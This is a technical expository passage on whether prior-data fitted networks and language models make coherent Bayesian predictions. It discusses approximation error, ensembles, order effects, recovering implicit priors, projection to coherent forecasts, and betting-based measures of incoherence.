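Approximation error can cause incoherence even when the other two parts are absent. Suppose a coin network has a single adjustable weight c and forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + c(h − t) after h heads and t tails. It trains on contexts of one and two tosses, equally often, with a uniform prior, unlimited data and perfect optimization. The best weight is about 0.134. The forecast is then slightly too low after one head (0.634, when the exact value is 0.667) and slightly too high after two heads (0.769, when the exact value is 0.75). The average error is only 0.0015 nats. But after one head the expected next forecast is 0.634 × 0.769 + 0.366 × 0.5 = 0.670, well above the current 0.634.

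The expected change after one head is always 2c² for this network, so the network is coherent only if c is zero. It would then always forecast 0.5, with an average error of 0.072 nats. Log loss therefore favours the incoherent network by a wide margin.

Real PFNs have millions of weights, but their training involves a similar compromise. The same weights are used for contexts of every size, and Nagler points out that the best weights for small datasets may differ from the best for large ones, because the exact predictions become more complex as data accumulate. Each update lengthens the context, so the network's errors may change from one update to the next. Nagler sees no reason to expect a PFN's predictions to match any implicit prior once the context is larger than those used in training. Some architectures also introduce error by marking each observation's position, which can make predictions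 depend on the order of the observations.

### How close trained networks come

The priors behind the leading tabular networks give no exact predictions to compare with, so Hülskamp and colleagues built a more tractable prior. They drew input columns from either a Gaussian distribution or TabICL's simulator, and generated the labels using a small random neural network with two hidden layers. They trained networks with TabICLv2's architecture from scratch on this prior. To get reference predictions, they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, pooling the results of 24 long chains for each test task.

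At context sizes from 4 to 4,096 rows, the networks' average loss was only slightly worse than the reference's. Networks trained equally on all table sizes deviated mostly at small contexts, while those trained mainly on small tables deviated at large ones. Stretching the inputs by a factor of 1.5 to 3 made them unusual under the prior but left the correct posterior unchanged. This widened the gap from the reference at every context size from 64 rows up.

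A tenth of the inputs accounted for 60% to 66% of the network's total divergence from the reference with 64 rows of context, and for over 80% with 1,024 rows or more. Most of these inputs lay near the boundary between the two classes, where the chains also disagreed most with one another, so the network's error at any one point is hard to separate from the reference's own error. In aggregate, the network's error was clearly larger. At 4,096 rows, its divergence from the pooled reference was 5.5 times that of a single chain, or 11 times for networks trained mainly on small tables.

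Ordinary calibration checks would have missed these errors. With 64 or more rows, the networks' average confidence was almost exactly right, but a predictor can be well calibrated overall and still be far from the exact posterior predictive distribution on particular inputs.

Hülskamp and colleagues had no reference available for the full TabICL prior, so they trained several copies of the same network with different random seeds and different simulated data, and compared the copies with each other. Estimation error fell as expected, in proportion to M raised to a power between −0.86 and −1.14, and dropped 30- to 50-fold over the range tested. Disagreement between copies fell quickly at first but levelled off beyond about 10,000 training datasets. With TabICLv2, the share of real test cases where two copies chose different classes fell only from 9.1% when the levelling-off began to 7.6% at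 the largest training scale. With nanoTabPFN, a small reimplementation of TabPFN, it fell from 6.7% to 3.7%.

Copies of larger networks disagreed somewhat less. When TabICLv2 grew from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters, the rate at which copies chose different classes fell from 7.5% to 5.9% on real tables with up to 1,000 rows of context. A finer measure of disagreement, based on the spread of the copies' predicted probabilities, fell by 41%. On synthetic tables drawn from the prior, the rate of differing choices fell less, from 9.4% to 8.2%.

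Hülskamp and colleagues suggest that most of the disputed cases are rare under the prior and so contribute little to the training loss. This fits the results on table sizes and stretched inputs, but the disagreement experiments do not measure rarity directly. There is stronger evidence that the disagreement persists. Separate training runs settle on different functions, and more data does not bring them together, which points to optimization error, perhaps with some approximation error.

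Disagreement between networks reveals only part of their error. Suppose the exact forecast is 0.5 and two networks forecast 0.6 and 0.8. Their divergences from the exact forecast average 0.122 nats, while the average of their forecasts, 0.7, has a divergence of 0.087 nats. Averaging removes 0.035 nats and leaves the 0.087 that comes from both networks erring in the same direction. If both had forecast 0.7, comparing them would not have revealed this shared error. Hülskamp and colleagues prove that the amortization error always splits in this way. The removable part can be estimated from the networks' outputs on simulated data, but estimating the shared part requires a reference, such as one from Markov chain Monte Carlo. They think that extra capacity mainly reduces the shared part.

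Averaging several networks (a *deep ensemble*) eliminates the removable part of the error. With 1,000 rows of context, it improved the log score on real tables by 1.7% to 3.1%, and an ensemble roughly matched a single network of the next larger size. Methods that vary the weights around one trained solution generally added much less. Another ensemble combined eight full-size TabICLv2 networks of 27.5 million parameters, each trained for about a quarter of the official number of steps. It beat its average member on all 51 real datasets in the TabArena benchmark. On the classification tables, its score was statistically level with that of the official network. Training took an estimated 37% of the elapsed time, but each prediction required eight times the computation. On a second benchmark, the gain in log score stayed at about 0.8% through all three stages of training, even as every member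 improved.

All of these results concern the predictions' distance from the target, not their incoherence. Hülskamp and colleagues compare each prediction with a reference, or with another network's prediction, in the same context. They never feed a network outcomes it generated itself. Exact predictions from the wrong prior are coherent but can be far from the target, and the example with 998 tosses shows that predictions can also be incoherent while staying close to it.

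An ensemble can be incoherent even when every member is coherent. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a coin is fair and another has a uniform prior. After one head, the equally weighted average of their forecasts gives heads a probability of 0.583. The average will be 0.625 after another head or 0.5 after a tail, so its expected value is 0.573, when coherence requires 0.583. A Bayesian who gave each view a prior probability of one half would start with the same forecasts but update the weights after each toss. After two heads, this Bayesian would give the uniform prior a weight of 4/7 and forecast 0.643, which raises the expected value to 0.583. An ensemble keeps its weights fixed, so it may reduce the amortization error without bringing the predictions closer to matching a prior.

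### How a bottleneck shapes the errors

Limited capacity can produce systematic errors, not just noise. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) show one way this happens in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*. They study Gaussian processes, for which exact prediction means solving a system of linear equations with one equation per observation. They construct a transformer in which each layer performs one step of an iterative solver, so a network with a fixed number of layers can take only a fixed number of steps. The error shrinks exponentially with depth, but the solver converges more slowly when there are more observations. For a standard smooth prior, their guarantee requires depth proportional to the size of the context.

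Kang and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 32 layers, and the results fit this account. Deeper networks came closer to the exact predictions, and at a fixed depth the gap grew with the size of the context. Training on a wider range of context sizes also helped. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. If trained networks do work this way, they use the same number of steps for a prediction and for the ones that follow it, although the problems differ in difficulty, so there is no particular reason for the errors to cancel.

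Cognitive scientists have studied a similar limit in people. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) draws on *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020). In this theory, a system of limited capacity that learns to approximate Bayesian inference has to concentrate on the distributions it encounters often. In one experiment, people repeatedly saw problems in which the evidence was very informative and the base rates were not. They learned to ignore base rates, and then made mistakes on problems where the base rates mattered. The theory also accounts for belief bias, in which the plausibility of a premise affects how people reason from it. A base rate of 50% for pneumonia, for example, is an implausible premise because it is far from anything people normally encounter.

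These errors depend on past experience and are all biased in the same direction. Someone who ignores base rates reasons like a Bayesian who starts by treating every hypothesis as equally likely. Their answers can be far from correct and still match a prior, though not the one stated in the problem.

Luo's PFN shows the effects of both training and capacity. It initially found only 6% of the variables that influence the outcome only when combined with another variable. Giving such combinations explicit weight in the simulator raised the rate to 36%, and using a larger network raised it to 52%. Changing the simulator also changed the exact posterior, so only the second increase is clearly due to capacity.

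Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of networks against two different priors in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. In one experiment, they filled a fixed number of virtual urns with balls in random proportions and trained transformers on draws from these urns. The correct prior for this training data gives equal weight to each urn and none to any other mixture of balls. An exact Bayesian would use this prior to work out which urn the draws came from. A simpler predictor would ignore the collection of urns and use a continuous prior over all proportions, which amounts to adding one imaginary ball of each colour to the counts, much like the coin formula (k + 1)/(n + 2).

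The trained transformers closely matched the exact predictor for the training data when there were few urns, and matched the simpler predictor when there were many. Wider networks and longer training both shifted the predictions towards those of the exact predictor, which has to store every urn. A narrow network's predictions could therefore be some distance from the exact predictor's while staying close to those of a different prior. In such a case, most of the amortization error need not involve incoherence.

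Between these two regimes, Wurgaft and colleagues describe the transformers' outputs as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight depends on the number of urns and the length of training, but not on the context. This rule fits the networks' outputs very closely in the urn experiments, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. Such a weight has the same defect as the fixed weights of an ensemble. Each predictor has a prior, but a fixed blend of the two generally has none, even if it treats every observation symmetrically. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the rule to sequences drawn from the training urns and have not yet extended it to urns that the networks never saw.

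## First view: one prior plus error

The people who build a PFN write a simulator, which defines a prior, and train the network to approximate that prior's predictions. They can therefore describe the network's output in any context as the exact posterior predictive distribution plus an error. On this view, no prior represents the network's predictions because of these errors, and no further explanation is needed.

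This view explains why the network predicts well at all, since the training loss has its minimum at the prior's predictions. It also fits Hülskamp and colleagues' experiments, in which the networks' average loss came close to that of a Markov chain Monte Carlo reference. And it suggests that a slower, more exact computation or a larger network should move the predictions towards a known target, and that a developer who wants a different target can change the simulator.

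This description fits any predictor. A network that forecasts heads with probability 0.5 in every context is also "a uniform prior plus error", although it has learned nothing from the tosses. To make a substantive claim, an advocate of this view has to add that the errors are small and behave like noise. The errors are often small on average, but it is harder to interpret the claim that they behave like noise, because a trained network contains no obvious source of randomness.

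### What "noise" can mean in a fixed network

The weights are fixed after training, so the same context in the same order produces the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Running the network again doesn't average out any error. The errors can count as noise only if something other than the network's own behaviour varies.

Across the many contexts, or datasets, that users bring to a network, its forecasts may be too high about as often as they are too low, with no simple pattern to the errors. The errors would then tend to cancel over many decisions. They would not cancel for a doctor who has one patient and so faces one fixed error. They also might not cancel in a coherence test, which compares a context with only the few contexts that can follow it.

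The error could also come from the order of the data. Many transformers mark the position of each observation, so they may give different forecasts after heads-tails and after tails-heads. Or the error could come from the training run, since networks trained with different random seeds learn different functions. Averaging over orders removes the first kind of variation, and averaging over networks removes the second but leaves any error that the networks share.

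In language models, the wording of a question is another thing that should not matter and does. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the effect of wording from more stubborn inconsistency in seven current models. Each question involved a claim X and a hidden variable z, such as whether a news source is careful, which the model had to infer from the source's record. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability of X, the probability of each state of z, and the probability of X given each state. The answers should satisfy

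P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), summed over the states of z

which has the same form as predictive coherence, with a hidden cause in place of future data. Potash measured the gap between the two sides in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

For some questions, Potash used three wordings and treated each gap as a fixed part plus a part that varies with the wording. If the varying part has variance σ², the average over three wordings still contains noise with variance σ²/3. Subtracting this amount leaves an estimate of the fixed part. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26. GLM's fixed part was 0.11, with a 95% interval that included zero, so averaging over wordings would remove most of its inconsistency. Gemini's was 0.28, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40, so much of its inconsistency would remain however many times a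 user rephrased the question.

Potash detected a fixed part in four of the seven models, though in GPT-6.1 Sol it was only 0.08. The fixed gaps mostly pointed in different directions on different questions, so they could look like noise across the whole collection even though each one came back every time. Nobody trained these general language models towards a single known prior, so the sizes of the gaps don't carry over to PFNs. But a PFN's errors can also look random across contexts while being completely repeatable within each one, as any fixed network's errors are.

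### A noise model with testable predictions

Psychology has a well-developed example of a "correct probabilities plus noise" account. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that people judge how probable an event is by counting the remembered occasions on which it happened, and that they misread each memory with a small probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average judgment is

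P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d

Although the misreadings are symmetric and random, they bias the average judgment towards one half. With d = 0.1, for example, an event with probability 0.10 gets an average judgment of 0.18.

Probability theory requires the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) to be zero. The model predicts that the sum of people's estimates will also average zero, because the biases in the two positive terms should cancel those in the two negative terms. Costello and Watts tested this with 83 people's judgments of 12 pairs of weather events. In 49% of cases, people rated "A and B" as more probable than one of its parts, though it can't be. The sum still averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 27.1 for individual sums.

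The same model gives a definite prediction for a coin network. Let p be the exact forecast now, and let a and b be the exact forecasts after one more head and one more tail. If the network replaces every exact forecast f by (1 − 2d)f + d, then

expected next forecast − current forecast = d(1 − 2d)(1 − 2p)(a − b)

With a uniform prior, one head so far and d = 0.05, the network forecasts 0.650. Its next forecast will be 0.725 or 0.500, with an expected value of 0.646. The forecasts should always drift towards one half, by an amount that shrinks as the data accumulate, and one value of d should fit every context. A network whose forecasts drifted away from one half would refute this version of "one prior plus noise". Saying only that a network is approximately Bayesian rules out much less.

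Even if the prediction held, "noise" might not be the only name for what is happening. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four language models, including GPT-4, about pairs of future events and found deviations from probability theory much like those in people. They compared the noise account with a rival, the Bayesian Sampler. In the rival account, a reasoner draws N mental samples of an event and combines them with a general prior about probabilities, whose strength is β. If θ is the underlying probability, the average answer is

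Nθ/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β)

Setting d = β/(N + 2β) turns this into the formula of Costello and Watts. The two accounts therefore predict identical average answers, although Costello and Watts assume a single set of probabilities with a noisy readout and the Bayesian Sampler adds a second prior that affects every answer. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the models' responses do not clearly separate the two. They favour the Bayesian Sampler because of other arguments that language models perform a kind of implicit Bayesian inference.

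### Averaging over the order of the data

Of these kinds of noise, sensitivity to order has the clearest cause. It comes from position encodings, which mark each item's place in a sequence. Language models need them because word order carries meaning, but for a set of coin tosses or patients they add information that the prediction should not use.

The order of the data can have very little effect on the predictions. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a test, on a classification task with 20 observations, of a transformer whose design does not enforce order invariance. For each of 60 test cases, the researchers compared the predictions from ten reorderings of the data. The average divergence from the exact prediction was about 0.005, and its standard deviation across orders was about 0.0005. The predictions in this test were nearly exact, and order contributed little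 to the remaining error.

Falck and colleagues' martingale tests treat a failure of the exact equalities as evidence that a language model is not Bayesian. One reply is that the standard is too strict, and that a transformer can be Bayesian in expectation, with predictions that are close to the exact ones once they are averaged over the possible orders. The reply has a precise form. Let p be the exact distribution, let q_π be the network's prediction for order π, and let q̄ be the average of these predictions over all orders. Then

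average of KL(p ‖ q_π) = KL(p ‖ q̄) + order-averaging gain

The gain is the average over orders of Σ p(y) log [q̄(y)/q_π(y)]. It can't be negative, because the negative logarithm is convex, and it is zero only if every order gives the same probabilities to the outcomes that can occur.

Suppose a network has seen one head and one tail, so that the exact forecast under a uniform prior is 0.50. It forecasts 0.55 if the head came first and 0.43 if the tail did. These forecasts diverge from the exact one by an average of 0.0075 nats. Averaging the two forecasts gives 0.49, which diverges by only 0.0002 nats. Nearly all the loss came from the order of the flips, and a user could remove that part by running the network on both orders and averaging the results.

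In data compression, these losses are extra bits of storage. A forecaster that gives probability q to the outcome that occurs can be used to store that outcome in about −log₂ q bits. The expected number of extra bits for a sequence, compared with the exact Bayesian predictor, is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. A network that loses 0.002 bits per toss would need only two extra bits to store 1,000 tosses, so it would compress almost as well as the exact predictor, whether or not its predictions depend on the order of the tosses.

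None of this restores a prior that represents the forecasts. Averaging forecasts over the possible orders of past observations guarantees only the first of Fortini and Petrone's two conditions for exchangeability, that forecasts do not depend on that order. The changed coin rule already meets this condition, so averaging does not alter the rule.

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) averages over permutations to satisfy the condition on past data, though only approximately. In a classification test, the averaging also reduced the divergence between predictions made with and without additional examples in the context, which the paper interprets as a sign of more Bayesian behaviour.

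Averaging the probabilities of whole sequences has a stronger effect than averaging the forecasts. For the changed coin rule, heads-tails and tails-heads would each get a probability of 0.158, the average of 0.150 and 0.167. The two tosses are then exchangeable, and a prior can reproduce their probabilities. But the averaging also changes the forecasts, so that the probability of heads after a head, for example, becomes 0.689. A network that is Bayesian in expectation over orders therefore has a small average loss, and one can construct an exchangeable predictor from it, but the network itself does not make that predictor's forecasts.

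### Reading a prior off the network's own continuations

If the network has absorbed one prior, it should be possible to find out which. Comparing the network's predictions with those of a candidate prior is a weak test, as Aswadi and colleagues show with a regression example. Two priors over a pair of coefficients, one a smooth bell shape and the other with a sharp spike, lead to posteriors with the same mean after one observation. Both then give the same average prediction for a new case, although under one prior, outcomes should fall near that average, and under the other, they should fall in two separate clusters. A researcher who measured only the error of the average prediction could not tell the priors apart.

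Aswadi and colleagues instead sample the network's own continuations, or rollouts, as they did with the coin network. Rollouts from an empty prompt sample the implicit prior, and rollouts from observed data sample the implicit posterior. For the coin, they generated 1,000 rollouts of 450 tosses from each starting point. The close match with the exact posteriors held for nine contexts of 32 tosses, produced by coins with biases from 0.1 to 0.9.

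It matters that they recovered the posterior as well as the prior. The coin rule in which the first toss keeps more influence than the second has no representing prior, but if its forecast stays fixed after two tosses, rollouts still produce a distribution over four coins that looks like one:

| Bias of the coin | Rollouts from no data | That distribution updated on one head | Rollouts from one head |
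|---|---|---|---|
| 0.764 | 0.35 | 0.535 | 0.70 |
| 0.550 | 0.15 | 0.165 | 0.30 |
| 0.450 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0 |
| 0.236 | 0.35 | 0.165 | 0 |

After one head, Bayes' theorem leaves all four coins possible, but the rule's own continuations rule out two of them. The rollouts from no data would not have revealed this mismatch. A recovered prior describes the network's predictions only if updating it also gives the recovered posteriors. The trained coin network passed that test in the contexts examined.

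Aswadi and colleagues then turned to three harder families of tasks: draws from urns with balls of 12 kinds, examples from linear regressions with eight coefficients, and sequences from Markov chains with ten states, where the next state depends on the current one. Sequences from a Markov chain are not exchangeable, but an analogous theorem applies. If a sequence's probability depends only on its first state and on how often each transition occurs, and if every state keeps recurring, the sequence is a mixture of Markov chains, with a prior over their transition probabilities. "One prior plus error" is therefore a possible description even when the order of the data matters.

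In each family, the researchers drew a fixed number of tasks at random and trained a network on only those tasks, so the exact training prior was a short list of tasks. With eight urns, eight regressions or four Markov chains, the recovered prior matched this list. Posteriors recovered from typical contexts also matched the exact posteriors, though less clearly for Markov chains.

With longer lists, the recovered posteriors shifted towards those of the continuous prior from which the researchers had drawn the tasks, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found for predictions. For lists of intermediate length, the prior that the network matched more closely changed during training. A network trained on 32 regressions first behaved more as if it had the continuous prior and later specialised in the 32. An advocate of this view therefore has to specify which prior they mean, because at some stages another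 prior describes the network better than the training prior, which is the natural choice.

The researchers gave the network trained on eight regressions a context of eight examples from a new regression that they had drawn from the continuous prior. The recovered posterior matched neither the exact posterior for the list of eight training regressions nor the one for the continuous prior. Such contexts are extremely improbable under the training prior, so the training loss would hardly have constrained the network's predictions on them. Contexts from new urns and new Markov chains caused no such mismatch.

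Aswadi and colleagues give two possible explanations but don't know which is right. The network may have a posterior that differs from both references. Or its continuations may not become exchangeable even in the long run, in which case they are not samples from any posterior. They did not verify the conditions that would decide between these explanations, and they know of no practical way to do so for a trained network. They argue that where the recovered distribution matches a known reference, the agreement is sufficient evidence. This is reasonable, but it limits the method. The method can confirm a prior that researchers already suspect, but its output is hardest to interpret when there is no reference to match, as with TabPFN.

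### The nearest coherent predictions

Another way to assign a network a prior is to correct its predictions as little as possible until they are coherent. Bruno de Finetti supplied the main argument for such a correction. He first defined forecasts as coherent if betting on them couldn't lead to a sure loss. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, he worried that a forecaster might then let the opponent influence the choice of probabilities. So he proposed a second definition that needs no opponent. Each forecast p incurs a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A set of forecasts is incoherent if some other set has a lower total penalty whatever happens.

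The two definitions agree for a geometric reason. A set of n forecasts is a point in n-dimensional space. Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every one that doesn't. The total penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the outcome points, so they fill a solid shape with outcomes at its corners. An incoherent forecast lies outside the shape. Moving it to the nearest point of the shape (*projection*) brings it closer to every corner, which lowers the penalty whatever happens.

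Suppose a network gives a patient a 1% chance of a disease when asked directly, but 11% when a user averages its updated forecasts over possible test results. Both are forecasts of the same event, so they are coherent only if they are equal. The nearest equal pair is 6% and 6%. Moving to that pair lowers the total squared-error penalty from 1.772 to 1.767 if the patient has the disease, and from 0.012 to 0.007 if not. The reduction is 0.005 in both cases, which equals the squared distance between the original pair and the new one.

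Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extend the result from squared error to every continuous scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, including log loss. Each rule has its own measure of distance, a Bregman divergence. If f is the incoherent forecast, g its projection and y any outcome, then

d(y, g) ≤ d(y, f) − d(g, f)

so the correction saves at least d(g, f) whatever happens. Their theorem covers forecasts of a finite number of events. A network's forecasts are conditional on a context, and Schervish and colleagues extend the equivalence to conditional forecasts, each of which incurs a penalty only if its condition is met.

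This gives an incoherent network a nearby set of coherent forecasts that score better, but those forecasts need not come from a prior over θ. For example, the coherent forecasts in the third column below lower the changed coin rule's total squared-error penalty by about 0.00013 for each of the four possible pairs of tosses.

| Forecast of heads | Changed rule | A coherent correction | Nearest exchangeable forecasts | Uniform prior |
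|---|---|---|---|---|
| First toss | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| Second toss, asked directly | 0.500 | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| Second toss, after a head | 0.700 | 0.692 | 0.689 | 0.667 |
| Second toss, after a tail | 0.333 | 0.326 | 0.322 | 0.333 |

The corrected forecasts give the first and second tosses different probabilities of heads, so no prior over a coin's bias can produce them. Averaging the probabilities of heads-tails and tails-heads gives the forecasts in the fourth column, which a prior can produce. This is also the smallest change, in squared distance, that makes the four sequence probabilities exchangeable. The original rule still scores better if the tosses come up tails-heads, because it gave that sequence a higher probability. The exchangeable version has the lower expected penalty for a coin of any fixed bias, so its advantage depends on the assumption that the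 data come from such a coin.

Neither correction recovers the uniform prior, although the rule differs from it in only one number. Both change several forecasts, including ones that were already right, because projection is done without information about where an error arose. A user also can't assume that a model's direct answers are always better or always worse than answers assembled from its other probabilities. On the questions where each model was most inconsistent, Potash found that Gemini's direct answers were further from the truth than its assembled ones, while those of Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were closer.

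The nearest point also depends on how one measures distance. For the patient with forecasts of 1% and 11%, squared error gives 6%. The Bregman divergence for log loss averages the log-odds instead and gives 3.4%. Each correction lowers the loss it is based on, whatever happens, but a doctor might order a scan at 6% and not at 3.4%. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) defines the nearest coherent beliefs relative to a chosen loss and offers natural justifications for two choices, a Kullback–Leibler divergence and the same divergence with its arguments swapped. Swapping the arguments here changes the answer from 3.4% to 6%. For a network trained with log loss, there is a stronger case for the log-loss divergence, though the network's users may care about a different loss.

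The nearest prior also depends on how the contexts are weighted. A network makes predictions in infinitely many contexts, and a total penalty requires a weight for each. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) uses such a weighting to extend the projection argument to infinite collections of beliefs, and the result ignores any incoherence confined to beliefs with a total weight of zero. The changed coin rule shows the effect of the weights, even for the second toss alone and only priors that forecast heads with probability (k + α)/(n + 2α) after k heads in n tosses. If all the weight is on the context with one head, the best fit is α = 0.75, a prior that favours biased coins. If all the weight is on the context with one tail, the best fit is α = 1, the uniform prior. Equal weights and squared error give α = 0.86. The training prior supplies one set of weights, but a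 hospital that uses the network sees its own mix of patients, and a different prior may be nearest to the network's predictions for them.

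## Second view: an implicit set of priors

The first view measures errors from a single prior, but it is often unclear which prior to use. For the changed coin rule, the nearest prior in one simple family varies from α = 0.75 to α = 1, depending on how much weight each context gets. The second view keeps the whole range by describing the network with a credal set of priors, and it treats disagreements between the network's answers as a sign of how far apart those priors are.

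The appeal of an implicit set of priors is clearest when the same forecast can be computed by two routes that disagree. For instance, the order-blind version of the changed coin rule gives heads on the second toss a probability of 0.500 by one route and 0.517 by the other, and nothing in the network makes either number its official answer. Reporting only 0.500 hides the conflict, while reporting the midpoint, 0.508, gives a number that neither route produced. "Between 0.500 and 0.517" is arguably a more faithful report, and it doesn't require anyone to know the exact predictions of the training prior.

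Leading tabular networks give different predictions for the same quantity when it is computed in different ways. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026) used version 3 of TabPFN to predict a wine's quality rating without using its colour. They then predicted the rating once assuming the wine was red and once assuming it was white, and averaged the two predictions, weighted by the model's own probabilities for the colour. This average was very different from the direct prediction. Every model they tested had such a gap on every dataset. They computed the averages exactly for classification, so those gaps are not sampling noise. TabFM had the smallest average gap on five of the ten classification datasets, TabDPT on four and TabPFN on one.

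These gaps are weaker evidence for a set of priors than they seem. A tabular network can only use columns that the known wines and the new wine share, so asking the direct question also removes the colour of the known wines. The routes therefore use different data, and even an exact Bayesian with a single prior could get different answers from them. Klötergens and colleagues derive their requirement from the true distribution, which doesn't depend on any training data. A violation proves that the model's predictions differ from the true distribution, but not that no prior could produce them.

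*Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) identifies another way for one prior to produce two different predictions. Nagler assumes that the prior keeps the inputs separate from their relationship to the outcome. If it doesn't, the prediction depends on whether the Bayesian counts the new case's inputs as evidence. The paper proves that even simple causal simulators can break this assumption. Mixing several well-behaved priors, as TabPFN, TabICL and Mitra do, can also break it, unless the mixed priors share either the part for the inputs or the part for the relationship. The difference between the two predictions disappears for typical cases once the posterior has concentrated. With small contexts, though, someone who computed both might infer two priors, even though both predictions come from the same prior and differ only because they answer slightly different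 questions.

The coin example has neither complication, so it is a fairer test of the second view.

### Buying and selling prices

A credal set gives each event a range of probabilities, from its *lower probability* to its *upper probability*. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, explain these as prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads. The lower probability is the highest price at which the agent will buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which the agent will sell it. At any price in between, the agent would rather not trade. For a Bayesian with one prior, the two prices are equal, and the agent will either buy or sell at that price.

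The statistician Peter Walley set two conditions for such prices. They *avoid sure loss* if at least one probability distribution lies within the bounds for every event. They are *coherent* if, in addition, each bound is as tight as the others allow. This coherence concerns bounds at one time, whereas predictive coherence compares current forecasts with future ones. Suppose an agent gives heads a range of 0.3 to 0.8 and tails a range of 0.4 to 0.6. A fair coin fits both ranges, so the prices avoid sure loss. But if the probability of tails is between 0.4 and 0.6, then so is the probability of heads, and the agent is asking $0.80 for a ticket that is worth at most $0.60 by its own bounds. Narrowing the range for heads to 0.4 to 0.6 makes the prices coherent. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) states the general result that bounds are coherent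 exactly when they are the lowest and highest values across some set of probability distributions.

If an agent takes its prices from such a set of priors, no opponent can arrange bets that guarantee it a loss. The statistician C. A. B. Smith proved this in 1961. The result extends to bets that are cancelled unless some condition holds, provided the agent prices them by updating every prior in the set on that condition.

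Under the second view, whether the coin network's two answers expose an agent to a sure loss depends on how the agent uses them. If it treats both as fair prices, it will buy a ticket on heads at $0.517 and sell one at $0.500, so an opponent can take the other side of both trades and keep the difference. An agent that uses $0.500 as its buying price and $0.517 as its selling price avoids this loss. Proponents of the second view recommend this interpretation, but they also have to show that it describes the network.

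### Measuring the size of a contradiction

De Finetti's test only sorts prices into those that allow a sure loss and those that don't. Probabilities rounded to two decimal places can fail the test, and so can probabilities rounded to ten, although rounding to ten places is hardly a defect. The amount of money lost doesn't measure how serious a failure is either, since an opponent can double it by doubling every stake.

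Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, therefore divide the sure loss by the amount at risk. For each bet, they work out the most that each side could lose and treat it as money held in escrow. An agent who buys a $1 ticket for $0.60 puts $0.60 in escrow, and the opponent puts in $0.40. Dividing the sure loss by the agent's total escrow gives the *rate of loss*, and dividing it by the opponent's gives the *rate of profit*. Neither rate changes if the stakes double. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, also use these rates to measure the incoherence of the standard practice of running classical hypothesis tests at a fixed significance level.

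Their theorem covers n events of which exactly one will happen. Let the agent's buying prices be p₁, …, pₙ and its selling prices q₁, …, qₙ. A sure loss is possible in two cases.

- If the selling prices add up to less than 1, the opponent buys equal tickets on every event. The highest rate of profit is (1 − Σq)/Σq.
- If the buying prices add up to more than 1, the opponent sells the agent equal tickets on the k most expensive events. To find k, start with the most expensive event and keep adding the next one until the total S of the k prices is at least 1 + (k − 1)p, where p is the next price in line. If that never happens, k = n. The highest rate of profit is (S − 1)/(k − S).

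Suppose a patient has exactly one of three illnesses, and a network that answers a separate yes-or-no question about each gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The total is 1.5. The opponent can sell the agent a $1 ticket on each illness, or on the first two only:

| Tickets sold to the agent | Agent pays | Sure loss | Opponent's escrow | Rate of loss | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
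| All three | $1.50 | $0.50 | $1.50 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First two | $1.30 | $0.30 | $0.70 | 3/13 | 3/7 |

Under the rule, the second row gives the rate of profit, because the two highest prices add up to 1.3, more than 1 + 0.2. The third ticket would bring in only $0.20 and tie up another $0.80 of the opponent's money. For the agent, buying all three tickets is worse. If the answers had been 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, also totalling 1.5, the opponent would have had to sell all three tickets, and the rate of profit would have been 1/3.

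The coin network's contradiction is much smaller. Selling heads at 0.500 is the same as buying tails at 0.500, so the agent's buying prices are 31/60 for heads and 30/60 for tails. They add up to 61/60, which gives a rate of loss of 1/61, or about 1.6%, and a rate of profit of 1/59. A different method from Reason and colleagues gives the same rate of loss. They show that the largest share of its wealth that an incoherent procedure can lose for certain is D/(1 + D), where D is the variation distance between the current predictive and the expected future predictive. Here D is 1/60, so the share is 1/61.

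### Whose probabilities are in the set?

The title of Schervish and colleagues' paper might seem to support the second view directly, since it describes sets of coherent probabilities as models of a degree of incoherence. These sets are *ε-contamination models*. Each contains every mixture (1 − ε)p* + εr, where p* is a fixed distribution and r can be any distribution. A larger ε makes a larger set. The formulas give a best rate of profit of ε/(1 − ε), so the size of the set measures the degree of incoherence.

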